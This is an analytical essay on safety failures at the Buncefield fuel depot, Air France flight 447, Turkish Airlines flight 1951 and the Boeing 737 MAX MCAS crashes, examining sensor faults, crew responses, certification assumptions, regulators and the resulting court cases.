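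The BBC's *Firms ordered to pay almost £10m over Buncefield blast* lists fines of £3.6 million for Total, £1.45 million for HOSL, £300,000 for British Pipeline Agency, and £1,000 each for Motherwell and TAV. The regulators' report lists only £2.6 million for Total, but the BBC's figure fits better with the total of £9.5 million in fines and costs in the Environment Agency's *Buncefield* (2025). The amounts are a poor guide to each company's share of the blame, because Motherwell had already gone into liquidation and the padlock that it and TAV overlooked could have prevented the explosion.

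The sentencing judge blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency, and noted that the prosecution had not made cost cutting a major part of its case. Vernon remembers the depot's staff describing constant cuts to resources. The two accounts are compatible because the court did not have to decide whether cuts had contributed to the explosion.

The regulators wrote that the explosion had taught them nothing new about preventing major accidents. They repeated several established principles: everyone from the board to the suppliers should know which equipment is critical for safety, repeated temporary fixes should lead to an investigation, and staff need enough time for safety work. Auditors should also check whether people follow procedures, since the auditors at Buncefield had mostly checked that procedures existed. HOSL's board met twice a year and never scrutinized the depot's safety report,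 which a contractor had written. Steel observed that a scenario about overfilling Tank 912 was central to that report.

The regulators said less about their own role. They stated that they had improved their methods since the explosion, but did not examine whether better supervision could have prevented it. *Highlights of our Buncefield Discussion* (2018), a set of workshop notes, lists HSE among those at fault because it had not finished assessing the safety report two or more years after receiving it. This is weak evidence, since the notes put a question mark beside the length of the delay, but regulators who investigate a site they supervised have a reason to look harder at the companies than at themselves.

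### Overfill protection since Buncefield

In *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007), the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board called for high-integrity systems to prevent overfilling. A joint group of regulators and industry followed in 2009 with standards for overfill prevention and automatic shutdown, according to HSE's *Buncefield 20 years on* (2025).

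German advisers focused more directly on hidden faults. According to Mark Hailwood, a German safety specialist writing in the Loss Prevention Bulletin, they called for overfill protection that either has a backup or monitors itself. They also wanted faults in the gauge, the protection or the valves to be detected quickly, and operators to stop filling the tank when one is found. Hailwood says these criteria effectively rule out mechanical devices like the one at Buncefield. If the calculation above is roughly right, finding faults quickly is at least as valuable as adding another layer of protection.

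It is hard to tell how well British companies follow the newer standards. The Environment Agency says it has worked with the companies at Buncefield to make sure they implemented the 2009 guidance. It adds that no major hazard site has had an accident with serious environmental effects beyond its boundary in the past 13 years. That is encouraging, but such accidents are rare anyway, and the figure excludes tanks that nearly overflowed. Neither regulator's anniversary statement gives the proportion of depots that meet the standards.

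At least one later installation had a similar weakness. HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023) describes a petrol overfill in a unit that captures vapor when staff load fuel into tankers and ships. The overfill protection and the emergency shutdown both relied on the unit's ordinary control system, so when that system failed, the overfill protection failed too. HSE told companies to check physically that every safety function was in place on their own units. A similar check at Buncefield would have exposed the unconnected stop button.

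## Air France 447 and the icing of speed probes, 2009

An Airbus A330 measures its airspeed with three separate probes and computers, but all three probes are exposed to the same weather. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals probably blocked the probes of Air France flight 447 as it crossed the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. One pilot's main speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, but within four and a half minutes the aircraft had hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Other A330 crews had lost their speed readings in similar conditions and landed safely.

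### From blocked probes to manual flight

The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency (BEA), explains how the speed probes failed. Each probe is a tube that measures the pressure of the oncoming air. A computer compares this with the pressure of the surrounding air to calculate the speed, which it sends to systems including the autopilot, flight controls and engine management. A heater keeps ice out of the tube, but if ice crystals enter faster than the heater can melt them, they block the tube from inside and the calculated speed drops. The blockage usually clears by itself in a minute or two.

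The icing standard used to certify the A330 covered clouds of supercooled water, up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. Flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet when it flew into ice crystals. A probe could therefore meet the standard and still fail in these conditions.

The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then disagree, they reject both. They also react if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in a second. These checks work well when a single probe fails, but they cannot recover the true speed when ice blocks several at almost the same time. On flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the automatic engine control disconnected a few seconds later.

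The flight controls also switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn a pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. In normal law, the computers limit the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wings meet the air. If this angle becomes too steep, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The limit prevents a stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. In alternate law, the aircraft can stall, and the crew gets only a warning.

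Disconnecting the autopilot was sensible, because an autopilot working from false speeds can steer the aircraft dangerously. But the pilots then had to take over just when they had lost both their speed readings and their protection against a stall.

### What the crew saw and heard

The captain had left to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, and two copilots were at the controls. The aircraft then rolled to the right. The pilot flying corrected the roll but also pulled the nose up, to 11 degrees within about ten seconds. On this model, a blocked probe also makes the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet. Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, suggest that the pilot may have been trying to correct this false loss of height.

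Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds. He read out some of the messages on the warning screen and told his colleague several times to descend. The two control sticks on an Airbus do not move together, so he could not easily see that his colleague was still pulling back. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed.

Some of the displays encouraged the climb. The flight director, a pair of crossbars that show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and returned several times. According to the BEA's reconstruction, it returned in a mode that called for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, and later 1,400. The procedure for unreliable speed required crews to switch the flight director off, but nobody did. It is uncertain whether the pilot was following the bars.

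The stall warning, a voice calling "stall" followed by a cricket sound, depends partly on the measured speed. It sounded briefly twice in the first ten seconds after the disconnection. It should have lasted longer, but the false low speeds probably raised the angle of attack needed to trigger it. At about 46 seconds, the warning started again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying kept pulling the nose up, and the aircraft stalled.

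Then the warning stopped, although the stall had become much worse. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning cannot sound. The designers wanted to avoid false warnings when the airflow is too weak for the sensors. The ammonia detector in the cold store example has a similar weakness, because it reads zero in the worst leaks.

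About half a minute later the pilot pushed the nose down. The speeds became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who did not know about the 60-knot limit could have concluded that pushing forward was causing the problem. But on two later occasions the warning restarted as the pilot pulled up. The 60-knot limit also cannot explain why he had pulled back during the 54 seconds when the warning was working. The captain returned just as those 54 seconds ended, so he was not in the cockpit to hear the clearest evidence of a stall.

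### Earlier crews and the memorized procedure

The BEA studied 13 other events in which an A330 or the closely related A340 lost reliable speed readings in cruise. Four happened at Air France and nine at four other airlines. All 13 took place at or above 34,000 feet, and 12 at temperatures below −40 °C, so the icing standard covered none of them.

The autopilot disconnected every time, and the stall warning sounded in nine cases. Every aircraft remained within its safe limits. Crews kept their altitude to within about 1,000 feet, apart from some deliberate descents. But the BEA found no sign in the flight data or the crews' accounts that anyone had applied the unreliable-speed procedure, including the part pilots were supposed to know by heart. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, although two of them realized that the speeds were wrong.

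A comparison of crew statements from 17 events helps to explain this. Pilots found the situation hard to analyze, and some had trouble choosing a procedure among so many warnings. Others had no doubt that the speeds were wrong, so they thought a procedure for "unreliable" speeds did not apply. Many noticed the stall warning but considered it inconsistent with the situation.

A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003 resembled flight 447 more closely. After ice blocked at least two probes, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them as far as the stick would go. The stall warning sounded several times, but they responded by pushing the nose down hard, and the altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The BEA had no crew report for this event, and included it because of what was found on flight 447's recorders.

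The BEA assembled these cases after the crash, so they do not show how much each company knew beforehand. The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), which summarises the faults for which the appeal court convicted Airbus and Air France, gives more direct evidence of what they knew. It refers to recurring incidents at Air France in 2008 and 2009, which crews had reported. The court found that the airline had handled the reports poorly and had not given pilots the information they needed. It also found that Airbus had the means to alert airlines but had delayed important decisions about training through its silence and procrastination. Air France had begun replacing its Thales probes with a newer model but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

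Air France's 2008–2009 training program included a briefing on false speed readings and a simulator exercise, which all three pilots had completed. The pilot flying had done the exercise only four months before the accident. But it took place shortly after takeoff, with the flight controls in normal law and no alarms. Air France and Airbus considered this the most critical case because the aircraft was near the ground. That was a reasonable choice for a single exercise, but it did not prepare crews to fly manually at high altitude with several warnings at once. The briefing booklet also listed the stall warning as an aid, whereas many crews in the real events had distrusted it.

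### Why the failure counted as "major"

Certification rules sorted failures into four classes of severity and set an acceptable probability for each. Airbus classed the loss of speed readings as "major", the second-lowest class, on the assumption that a crew would recognize the problem and respond correctly. A pilot can keep an aircraft at a safe speed without a speed indicator by setting a known nose angle and engine thrust. The memorized steps gave the crew settings to use while they looked up more exact ones. Boeing later made a similar assumption about pilots when it certified the 737 MAX.

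The written procedure required crews to perform the memorized steps only if the false speed readings affected the safety of the flight, which they had to judge in the middle of the emergency. Air France had also split Airbus's procedure in two. If a crew decided that the flight was not in danger, they could go directly to the longer checklist, which did not remind them to turn off the automatic systems.

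In the 13 events, the crews mostly kept the aircraft steady, or descended, until the readings came back. Airbus's classification had assumed that crews would stay safe in a different way, so the events seem to support it only if one looks just at how they ended. The aircraft was safe as long as nobody made a large mistake, and the events provided little evidence about how often someone would.

If one such event in 20 ended in a crash, a risk that no airline would accept, the probability of 13 safe landings in a row would still be about 51% (0.95^13). There were more than 13 events, which makes a rate as high as one in 20 less plausible, but there were still too few safe landings to show that the danger was negligible.

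According to the BEA, designers can rely on crews in this way only if the signs of the failure are noticeable and credible and the crew can identify it quickly. Pilots must also know the memorized steps well enough to perform them without working out the cause, and nothing in the cockpit should suggest a different action. Flight 447 met few of these conditions. The pilots noticed the loss of speed readings almost immediately, but their practice had not made the response automatic, and the flight director at times indicated a climb.

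Crew reports could have revealed much of this without an accident. They showed that pilots usually had not taken the actions on which the failure's classification depended. An analyst who checked only whether each aircraft had landed safely would have missed this and judged the failure tolerable.

According to the Cour d'appel de Paris, by keeping the failure at "major", Airbus left the European regulator, EASA, unable to order changes to the procedure and training. The next class up, "dangerous", would have allowed the aircraft to be grounded. The regulator's decision therefore depended on the manufacturer's view of pilots, which is an example of an inter-organizational precursor. This may not be the whole explanation, though, because EASA could have questioned the classification itself. Under EASA's guidance, repeated events could amount to an unsafe condition, which it defined to include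 a workload so heavy that a crew could not be relied on.

### The crew's handling and the limits of the organization

The BEA's evidence supports the view that the crew's handling was decisive. In a simulation of the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft's nose angle and altitude changed only slightly, and it rolled slowly, which a pilot could have corrected. Oliver and colleagues likewise found no immediate risk until the pilot's inputs moved the aircraft toward the edge of safe flight.

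Oliver and colleagues explain the crash through the idea of organizational limits, which William Starbuck and Moshe Farjoun developed from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. An organization can do only so much with its current skills, policies and technology, and it is likely to fail when circumstances demand more. Cockpit automation has helped reduce accidents by keeping aircraft within safe limits, but it leaves pilots with little practice near those limits. On flight 447, there was more ice than the probes' heaters could clear, and the resulting failure went beyond what the crew had learned to handle.

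Oliver and colleagues also point to how casually the captain left the cockpit. He left the least experienced pilot flying toward a storm without clear instructions about the weather, and it was unclear which copilot was in charge. The BEA adds that the rules did not require teamwork training for two copilots flying without a captain.

The study is based on a detailed timeline that combines the cockpit recordings and flight data with the BEA's commentary and a book by an A330 pilot. All three researchers examined it independently before agreeing on the limits involved. But the timeline begins with the flight, so it cannot show why the probes were still in use or why Airbus had not changed the classification. Other crews of highly automated aircraft also lost their speed readings but kept control, so a lack of practice alone cannot explain why this crew did not.

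The BEA asked whether a different crew would have behaved the same way. Its evidence suggests that they would have in some respects but not others. Crews commonly failed to use the procedure and doubted the stall warning, so replacing these pilots would probably not have solved either problem. Pulling the nose up through almost a minute of continuous warnings was unusual. The TAM pilots had started with a similar mistake but reversed it when they heard the warning. The Air France pilots' handling turned a brief failure into a crash, but Airbus and Air France had been relying on a response that crews seldom gave.

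### Was it a crime?

The French courts took almost 17 years to reach a conviction. The companies faced a charge of involuntary manslaughter, which requires that negligence or a similar fault caused the deaths. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial in 2021.

The trial court acquitted both companies on April 17, 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), the judge listed four acts of negligence by Airbus and one by Air France. But the court held that nobody could prove a "certain causal link" between the errors and the accident, DW's *France* (2023) reported. The prosecutors had recommended against a conviction, but their office then appealed the acquittal.

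On May 21, 2026, the appeal court reversed the acquittal and convicted both companies. Each received the maximum fine, €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports that the judges held the companies "solely and entirely responsible".

The two courts agreed that there had been negligence and disagreed about causation. The appeal court held that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. Apart from the classification and the failure to inform airlines, it blamed Airbus for two omissions:

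- The warning screen did not show a general message explaining the cause of the failure in its first seconds.
- Airbus had not introduced a procedure for recovering from a stall, as opposed to responding to the first signs of one.

The court blamed Air France for inadequate training and poor use of crew reports. It rejected Airbus's argument that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the accident.

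The court said that a clear message would have allowed the crew to react properly, but one copilot had identified the loss of speed within 11 seconds without one. A message might have directed them to the right procedure, though they might not have followed it. The case against the training is stronger, because earlier crews had not applied the procedure either, and the simulator exercise left out the conditions in which those crews had struggled.

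The court convicted the companies mainly for underestimating the danger of a known equipment fault and failing to prepare pilots for it. The judgment does not make it a crime simply to keep such equipment in service. An airline that kept using the same probes while replacing them, but warned its crews and trained them for the failure at high altitude, would have had a much better defense.

The conviction may not be final. Airbus announced in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that it would appeal to the Court of Cassation on questions of law, and noted that the judgment contradicted both the prosecutors' position and the earlier acquittal.

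## The Boeing 737: a faulty altimeter in 2009 and MCAS in 2018 and 2019

Boeing, like Airbus with the A330's speed probes, relied on pilots to recognize a sensor fault and respond in time. On several versions of the 737, one wrong reading could make the automation do something dangerous even though the aircraft carried a second, working sensor. Such a reading from a radio altimeter led to a crash near Amsterdam in 2009 that killed nine people. Wrong readings from angle-of-attack sensors led to two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people in total.

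### A landing mode at 2,000 feet

On February 25, 2009, Turkish Airlines flight 1951 was approaching Schiphol airport with 135 people aboard. The first officer, who was new to the 737, was flying under the captain's instruction, and a third pilot was there to catch anything they missed. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reconstructs the approach.

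A radio altimeter measures height above the ground by timing the echo of a radio signal. This aircraft had two, and the left one showed −8 feet while the aircraft was still high in the air. The left altimeter's computer labeled the reading as usable, so the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, kept using that altimeter and did not switch to the right one.

As the aircraft left 2,000 feet, the autothrottle entered a mode called "retard flare", which normally cuts the engines to idle in the last 27 feet before touchdown. The right-hand autopilot was getting the correct height from the right-hand altimeter and kept following the path to the runway. With the engines at idle, it could stay on that path only by raising the nose further and further, and the aircraft kept slowing.

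At first, idle thrust looked normal to the crew because they had to slow down while descending to the approach path from above. Air traffic control had turned the aircraft toward the runway late and kept it at 2,000 feet. Over half of the approaches to that runway used this short turn. The controllers' rules allowed it only if they offered it to the pilots and cleared them to a lower altitude, which they usually did not do.

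The speed fell below the selected 144 knots at a height of 750 feet, while the pilots were still doing the landing checklist. At 126 knots the frame of the speed display changed color and flashed. At 460 feet the control columns began to shake, warning of a stall. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust. By then the aircraft had stalled at a height of about 350 feet, and recovery would have required at least 500 feet.

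### Eight years of altimeter trouble

Turkish Airlines had been complaining to Boeing about its radio altimeters since 2001. Other airlines had the same trouble, but a forum that Boeing chaired dropped the subject in December 2002 without a solution. Turkish Airlines suspected that moisture was corroding the antennas, so mechanics fitted gaskets and swapped parts, which helped only slightly. Between January 2008 and February 2009 they recorded 235 altimeter faults on 52 aircraft, including 16 on the aircraft that crashed. The altimeters often passed their self-test, as the left altimeter from that aircraft did after the crash.

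Pilots reported only a small part of the problem. Data from the accident aircraft showed 148 wrong height readings in 1,143 flights over ten months. On two flights shortly before the crash, the autothrottle entered the landing mode too early, but the crews did not log it because the fault did not recur on the ground or on the way back. Turkish Airlines' flight safety department received 550 reports from crews in 2008, and none mentioned altimeters. The airlines treated the faults as a maintenance matter and did not warn their pilots.

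Boeing came closer to recognizing the danger. In January 2004 it added a warning to a guide that crews and mechanics consult before departure, not to use the associated autopilot or autothrottle for landing if a radio altimeter was out of order. That June its Safety Review Board discussed two flights on which the landing mode had come on at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing decided that this was not a safety problem, because it thought the fault was very unlikely below 500 feet and that pilots had enough warnings to step in.

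Boeing never gave pilots an equivalent instruction for an altimeter that failed in flight. It later explained that a checklist has to start from a clear alert, which this fault didn't produce. That may justify not writing a checklist, but without an alert, pilots needed to learn about the fault some other way. The Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should have sent them a bulletin in 2004.

The number of reports did not look alarming. Boeing received about 400,000 technical reports a year, and through 2008 only seven described the landing mode coming on because of a wrong height reading. Boeing estimated that 737s of this generation had 456 wrong altimeter readings without a failure warning in 2008, or one every 17,500 flight hours. On the accident aircraft, the rate was about one every 23 hours. That aircraft's altimeter errors may have been unusually frequent, but data from other airlines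 also showed several times as many errors as pilots had reported.

Measuring the rate per flight hour also made the danger look smaller, because the landing mode can come on early only during an approach. If the approach takes ten minutes of a three-hour flight, the rate per hour of approach is 18 times the rate per flight hour.

Boeing developed a partial fix. From 2006, new aircraft had software that compared the two altimeters and blocked the landing mode if their readings differed by more than 20 feet, although later tests showed that it did not always work. The software could not run on about 1,200 older aircraft with another manufacturer's autothrottle, including the one that crashed. Turkish Airlines flew both kinds, so the same fault could have different results on two similar aircraft, and nobody had told the airline's pilots this.

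### Dekker's study and the American objections

The Dutch Safety Board asked Sidney Dekker, a human factors professor who had also flown the 737 part-time, to study the crew's actions. In *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, Dekker (2009) called the accident an "automation surprise", in which automation does something its users have no reason to expect. The pilots knew that the left altimeter was wrong, but Boeing's pilot manuals and training had not told them that the autothrottle always took its height from that altimeter, even with the right autopilot flying. Dekker thought the crew would have believed that using the right-hand system protected them.

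Dekker also explained why three pilots could miss the falling speed. For 70 seconds the aircraft did what they wanted. The engines should then have increased thrust but did not, and people are bad at noticing when something fails to happen, especially while busy with a checklist. The captain had nearly 11,000 hours on the 737, and Turkish Airlines' training at least matched the industry standard, so Dekker doubted that other airlines were any safer. After the crash, Boeing told crews to monitor their instruments carefully. Dekker objected that this left "a single-failure pathway in place".

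The omission from the manuals is well established, but what this crew believed is less certain. The first officer was flying from the right-hand seat, which is enough to explain the use of the right autopilot. He also announced "second autopilot engaged", which suggests that the crew had tried to engage the left one as well. They are unlikely to have done that if they were trying to keep the left altimeter out of the system.

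A US team from the NTSB, the FAA and Boeing commented on the draft report. It argued that speed is the first thing any pilot should watch, that the aircraft gave several clear warnings, and that the crew could easily have recovered. It also said the crew should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because they had not finished preparing to land. The Board agreed that the crew should have abandoned the approach and that they handled the recovery poorly. Its simulator tests showed that immediate full thrust would have saved the aircraft.

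A New York Times investigation, which the NZ Herald republished in January 2020, compared the draft with the final report and concluded that the Board had played down criticism of Boeing. The Board had added American statements about the pilots' mistakes, some almost word for word, and removed a remark calling the lack of a software fix for the older aircraft "remarkable". Dekker estimated that only about a page of the study was included in a 90-page report. The Board replied that it had used the parts it considered relevant and that amending a draft after comments was normal. Joe Sedor, who had led the American team, also said the process was not unusual.

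The published comments support part of this criticism. The draft concluded that Boeing and the FAA "could and should, in all fairness" have recognized the safety problem, while the final conclusion says only that they "could have". The Board also split up the draft's human factors section and spread parts of it through the report. But Britain's accident investigators, who had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, had also questioned the word "remarkable". They had questioned a conclusion, later dropped, that the altimeter system did not meet all certification requirements. The Board also rejected several American requests, and its final report still describes the autothrottle design as unsafe and says Boeing should have seen this in 2004.

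The Board kept Dekker's study confidential for more than ten years, during which Boeing designed the 737 MAX and the FAA certified it. The Board published the study the day after the New York Times investigation appeared, according to *A Decade Later, Dutch Officials Publish a Study Critical of Boeing*. Earlier publication would have informed airlines and pilots, but it probably would not have changed the new design, since Boeing and the FAA had already read and disputed the draft's criticisms.

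### How MCAS worked

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines, which it had to mount farther forward and higher than on earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made it too easy for a pilot to pull the nose up toward a stall. Certification rules require that pilots have to pull harder on the control column as the plane nears a stall. To meet these rules, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

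In the version that entered service in 2017, MCAS worked as follows:

1. It was available only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. It took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors, and the side it used alternated between flights.
3. If the angle was too high, it moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
4. A pilot could interrupt it by using the trim switches on the control column, which also move the stabilizer.
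5. If the angle still read too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again, and it could repeat this indefinitely.

With an accurate sensor, the measured angle of attack would fall as the nose came down, and MCAS would stop. A sensor stuck at a high reading would activate MCAS repeatedly, and two uncorrected activations could move the stabilizer close to its limit.

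Boeing's original version of MCAS moved the stabilizer by no more than 0.6 degrees and required a second sign of trouble, high g-forces, before it activated. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the stabilizer had to move further to have the same effect. Boeing also dropped the g-force condition, so a single faulty sensor could now activate the system.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, apart from an entry in a list of abbreviations. It reasoned that a malfunction would look like a runaway stabilizer, in which the stabilizer keeps moving without a command. Pilots had already memorized a procedure for this, which ended with using two switches to cut off the stabilizer's electric motor. They could then move the stabilizer by hand by turning a wheel beside the seat.

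### Four seconds to react

Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", the class that Airbus had used for the loss of speed readings. It assumed that a pilot would begin to respond in about four seconds, when MCAS would have moved the stabilizer by roughly one degree. After ten seconds, MCAS would have moved it the full 2.5 degrees. According to the House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the MAX, Boeing knew that a slow response was dangerous. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic.

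In 2019 the NTSB found that the simulator tests behind Boeing's classification had reproduced the stabilizer movement MCAS would cause, but not the sensor failure that would trigger it. A real failure also made one control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so a crew had several possible problems to sort out before MCAS started.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on October 29, 2018, with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook from takeoff. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the trim switches while the first officer searched for the right checklist. The captain then handed over control. The first officer did not trim back far enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

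The captain had responded promptly each time, as Boeing had assumed a pilot would. But he did not recognize a runaway stabilizer, perhaps because the procedure described continuous movement, and this movement stopped whenever he used the trim switches and then started again.

Another Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They eventually used the cutoff switches, with help from a third pilot traveling in the cockpit, and continued to Jakarta. Their report mentioned the disagreeing speed and altitude readings but not the shaking column or the cutoff switches, so the next crew did not learn how the first crew had saved the aircraft.

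### What Boeing knew before the first crash

In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing kept the single-sensor design because it treated the pilots as the backup in its analysis. That decision is hard to defend after the Turkish Airlines crash, in which the automation also acted on one bad sensor while a good one was available. Boeing told the New York Times, in the investigation carried by the NZ Herald, that the accidents involved "fundamentally different system inputs and phases of flight". That is true, but software that compared each aircraft's paired sensors would have addressed both faults, and Boeing had already written such software for the altimeters.

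The MAX was supposed to display an "AOA DISAGREE" alert when its two angle-of-attack sensors gave different readings, but because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. Neither of the aircraft that crashed had this display. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided the alert was not necessary for safe flight, and planned a correction in a software update due in 2020. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.

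The alert would not have told pilots about MCAS, so it might not have saved either flight. It could have been more useful to Lion Air's mechanics, who had fitted the misaligned sensor the day before the crash. An alert on the next flight would have directed them to it.

### Between the crashes

In October 2018, the anomaly that Boeing had analyzed as a possibility occurred. On November 7 the FAA issued an emergency directive that warned that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and required airlines to tell pilots how to stop them. The directive did not mention MCAS, FlightGlobal reported. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines three days later, and many pilots learned only then that it existed.

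The FAA then estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. It used a standard calculation called the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which it finished on December 3. The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft (FlightGlobal) and an average aircraft life of 45 years (International Business Times). It also assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond successfully within ten seconds (AIN, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019).

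The House committee published the estimate in December 2019, and its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with passengers' lives. The FAA's administrator replied that the agency had made the estimate to decide how quickly Boeing must fix MCAS. Boeing said its own analysis agreed with the FAA's and that both had followed the established process.

The figure of 15 accidents assumes that MCAS would stay unchanged for 45 years, which nobody planned. The relevant risk was the risk during the months that Boeing needed for new software. If 400 aircraft flew for six months, and the risk was the same for every year of flying, the expected number of accidents was 15 × (400 × 0.5) ÷ (4,800 × 45), or about 0.014. A regulator might accept a risk of about 1.4% for a short time rather than ground a new fleet.

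But that answer depends almost entirely on the assumed failure rate for crews. If half of them failed instead of one in a hundred, the expected number of accidents would be 50 times higher, at about 0.7, giving an even chance of at least one crash within six months. By December 2018 the FAA knew of two crews who had faced this fault. One had landed with the help of a third pilot, and the other had crashed. These flights gave little support for a 1% failure rate, although two flights are too few to establish a rate and neither crew had seen the directive. The FAA also had no experience showing that a directive would lower the rate that far.

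The next crew to face the fault, on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, had the directive. Their left sensor failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. The pilots used the cutoff switches less than a minute after MCAS first activated, but by then it had already pushed the stabilizer a long way down. They had left the engines at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail kept them from turning the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric motor back on, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived and crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

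The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other countries had. It told FlightGlobal that another risk assessment, completed on March 12, had supported the grounding. By then, the MAX had had roughly two fatal accidents per million flights, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The December estimate implied one per 26 million flights, assuming each aircraft made five flights a day.

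Congress later ordered a review of the method. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA's handbook and orders gave no explicit guidance on how decision-makers should treat uncertainty in the results. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes figures that looked precise but rested partly on subjective judgments. A range of results for different crew failure rates would have shown the FAA that it was relying on a guess. HSToday reported that the US transport department's inspector general also asked the FAA to document how it decides whether to ground a fleet and to update the handbook, and that the FAA agreed.

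### Delegation, disclosure and simulator training

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the manufacturer pays them. The FAA has long argued that it could not otherwise certify complex aircraft, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the design best. For the MAX, the agency delegated most of the work to Boeing, including the safety assessment of MCAS. It did so partly because it regarded the aircraft as an update of a familiar design.

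Delegation was only part of the reason the FAA misunderstood MCAS. Boeing also gave different information to the FAA offices that dealt with the aircraft's design and with pilot training. In 2016 the training office agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It thought the system worked only in rare high-speed maneuvers, because Boeing had not told it about the extension to low speeds. Other FAA staff knew about the extension, but Boeing had not sent them an updated safety assessment. This resembles Turner's account of incubation, in which people hold pieces of information that nobody puts together, except that here some of those people also had a reason to keep the pieces apart.

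Boeing had a financial reason to avoid simulator training for the MAX. It had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course. Simulator sessions are expensive and take pilots off flights, and Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required them. MCAS, a new system that moved the stabilizer by itself, might have led the FAA's training office to require them. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that office about MCAS.

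Congress tried to correct some of this in December 2020 with a law that, according to the National Academies, aimed to strengthen the FAA's direct oversight of certification and added safety reporting requirements. The law kept delegation, and it probably had to, because the FAA does not have enough engineers to do the work itself.

### The case against the crews and airlines

Some pilots and officials think that better crews would have saved both aircraft, and there is evidence for this. Indonesia's investigators found that the Lion Air crew coordinated poorly and that the first officer had struggled with procedures in training. They also criticized the airline for poor fault reports and for having no record that mechanics had tested the replacement sensor, which a Florida shop had misaligned during repair.

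In the Ethiopian case, the American and French investigation agencies complained that Ethiopia's final report of December 2022 covered the crew's actions too briefly. The pilots had not reduced thrust, and they had cut off the stabilizer motor without first using it to bring the stabilizer back to a safe position. The FAA's directive included this use of the motor only as an option in a note, which the crew had to remember while the control column was shaking and the aircraft was close to the ground.

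These criticisms are mostly fair, but they do not justify Boeing's assumption. Boeing sold the MAX to airlines around the world and had to expect ordinary crews, including weak ones. Its safety analysis depended on whether nearly all pilots would recover, not on whether an excellent pilot could. Sedor, who went on to oversee the NTSB's work on the MAX crashes, told the New York Times that the accidents had many causes and warned against attributing them only to the number of sensors. Still, a second sensor was the one safeguard that did not depend on better crews.

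### The redesign and the courts

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020. The new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. MCAS can activate only once each time the angle rises too high, and pilots can always counter it by pulling on the column. Boeing also made the disagree alert work on every aircraft, and the FAA required simulator training that covers MCAS. After the Turkish Airlines crash, the FAA had already ordered airlines to equip older 737s with software that compares the radio altimeters.

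In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company complied with the settlement's terms for three years. In March 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, one of the two technical pilots. He was the only person prosecutors charged, and his lawyers argued that Boeing had made him a scapegoat.

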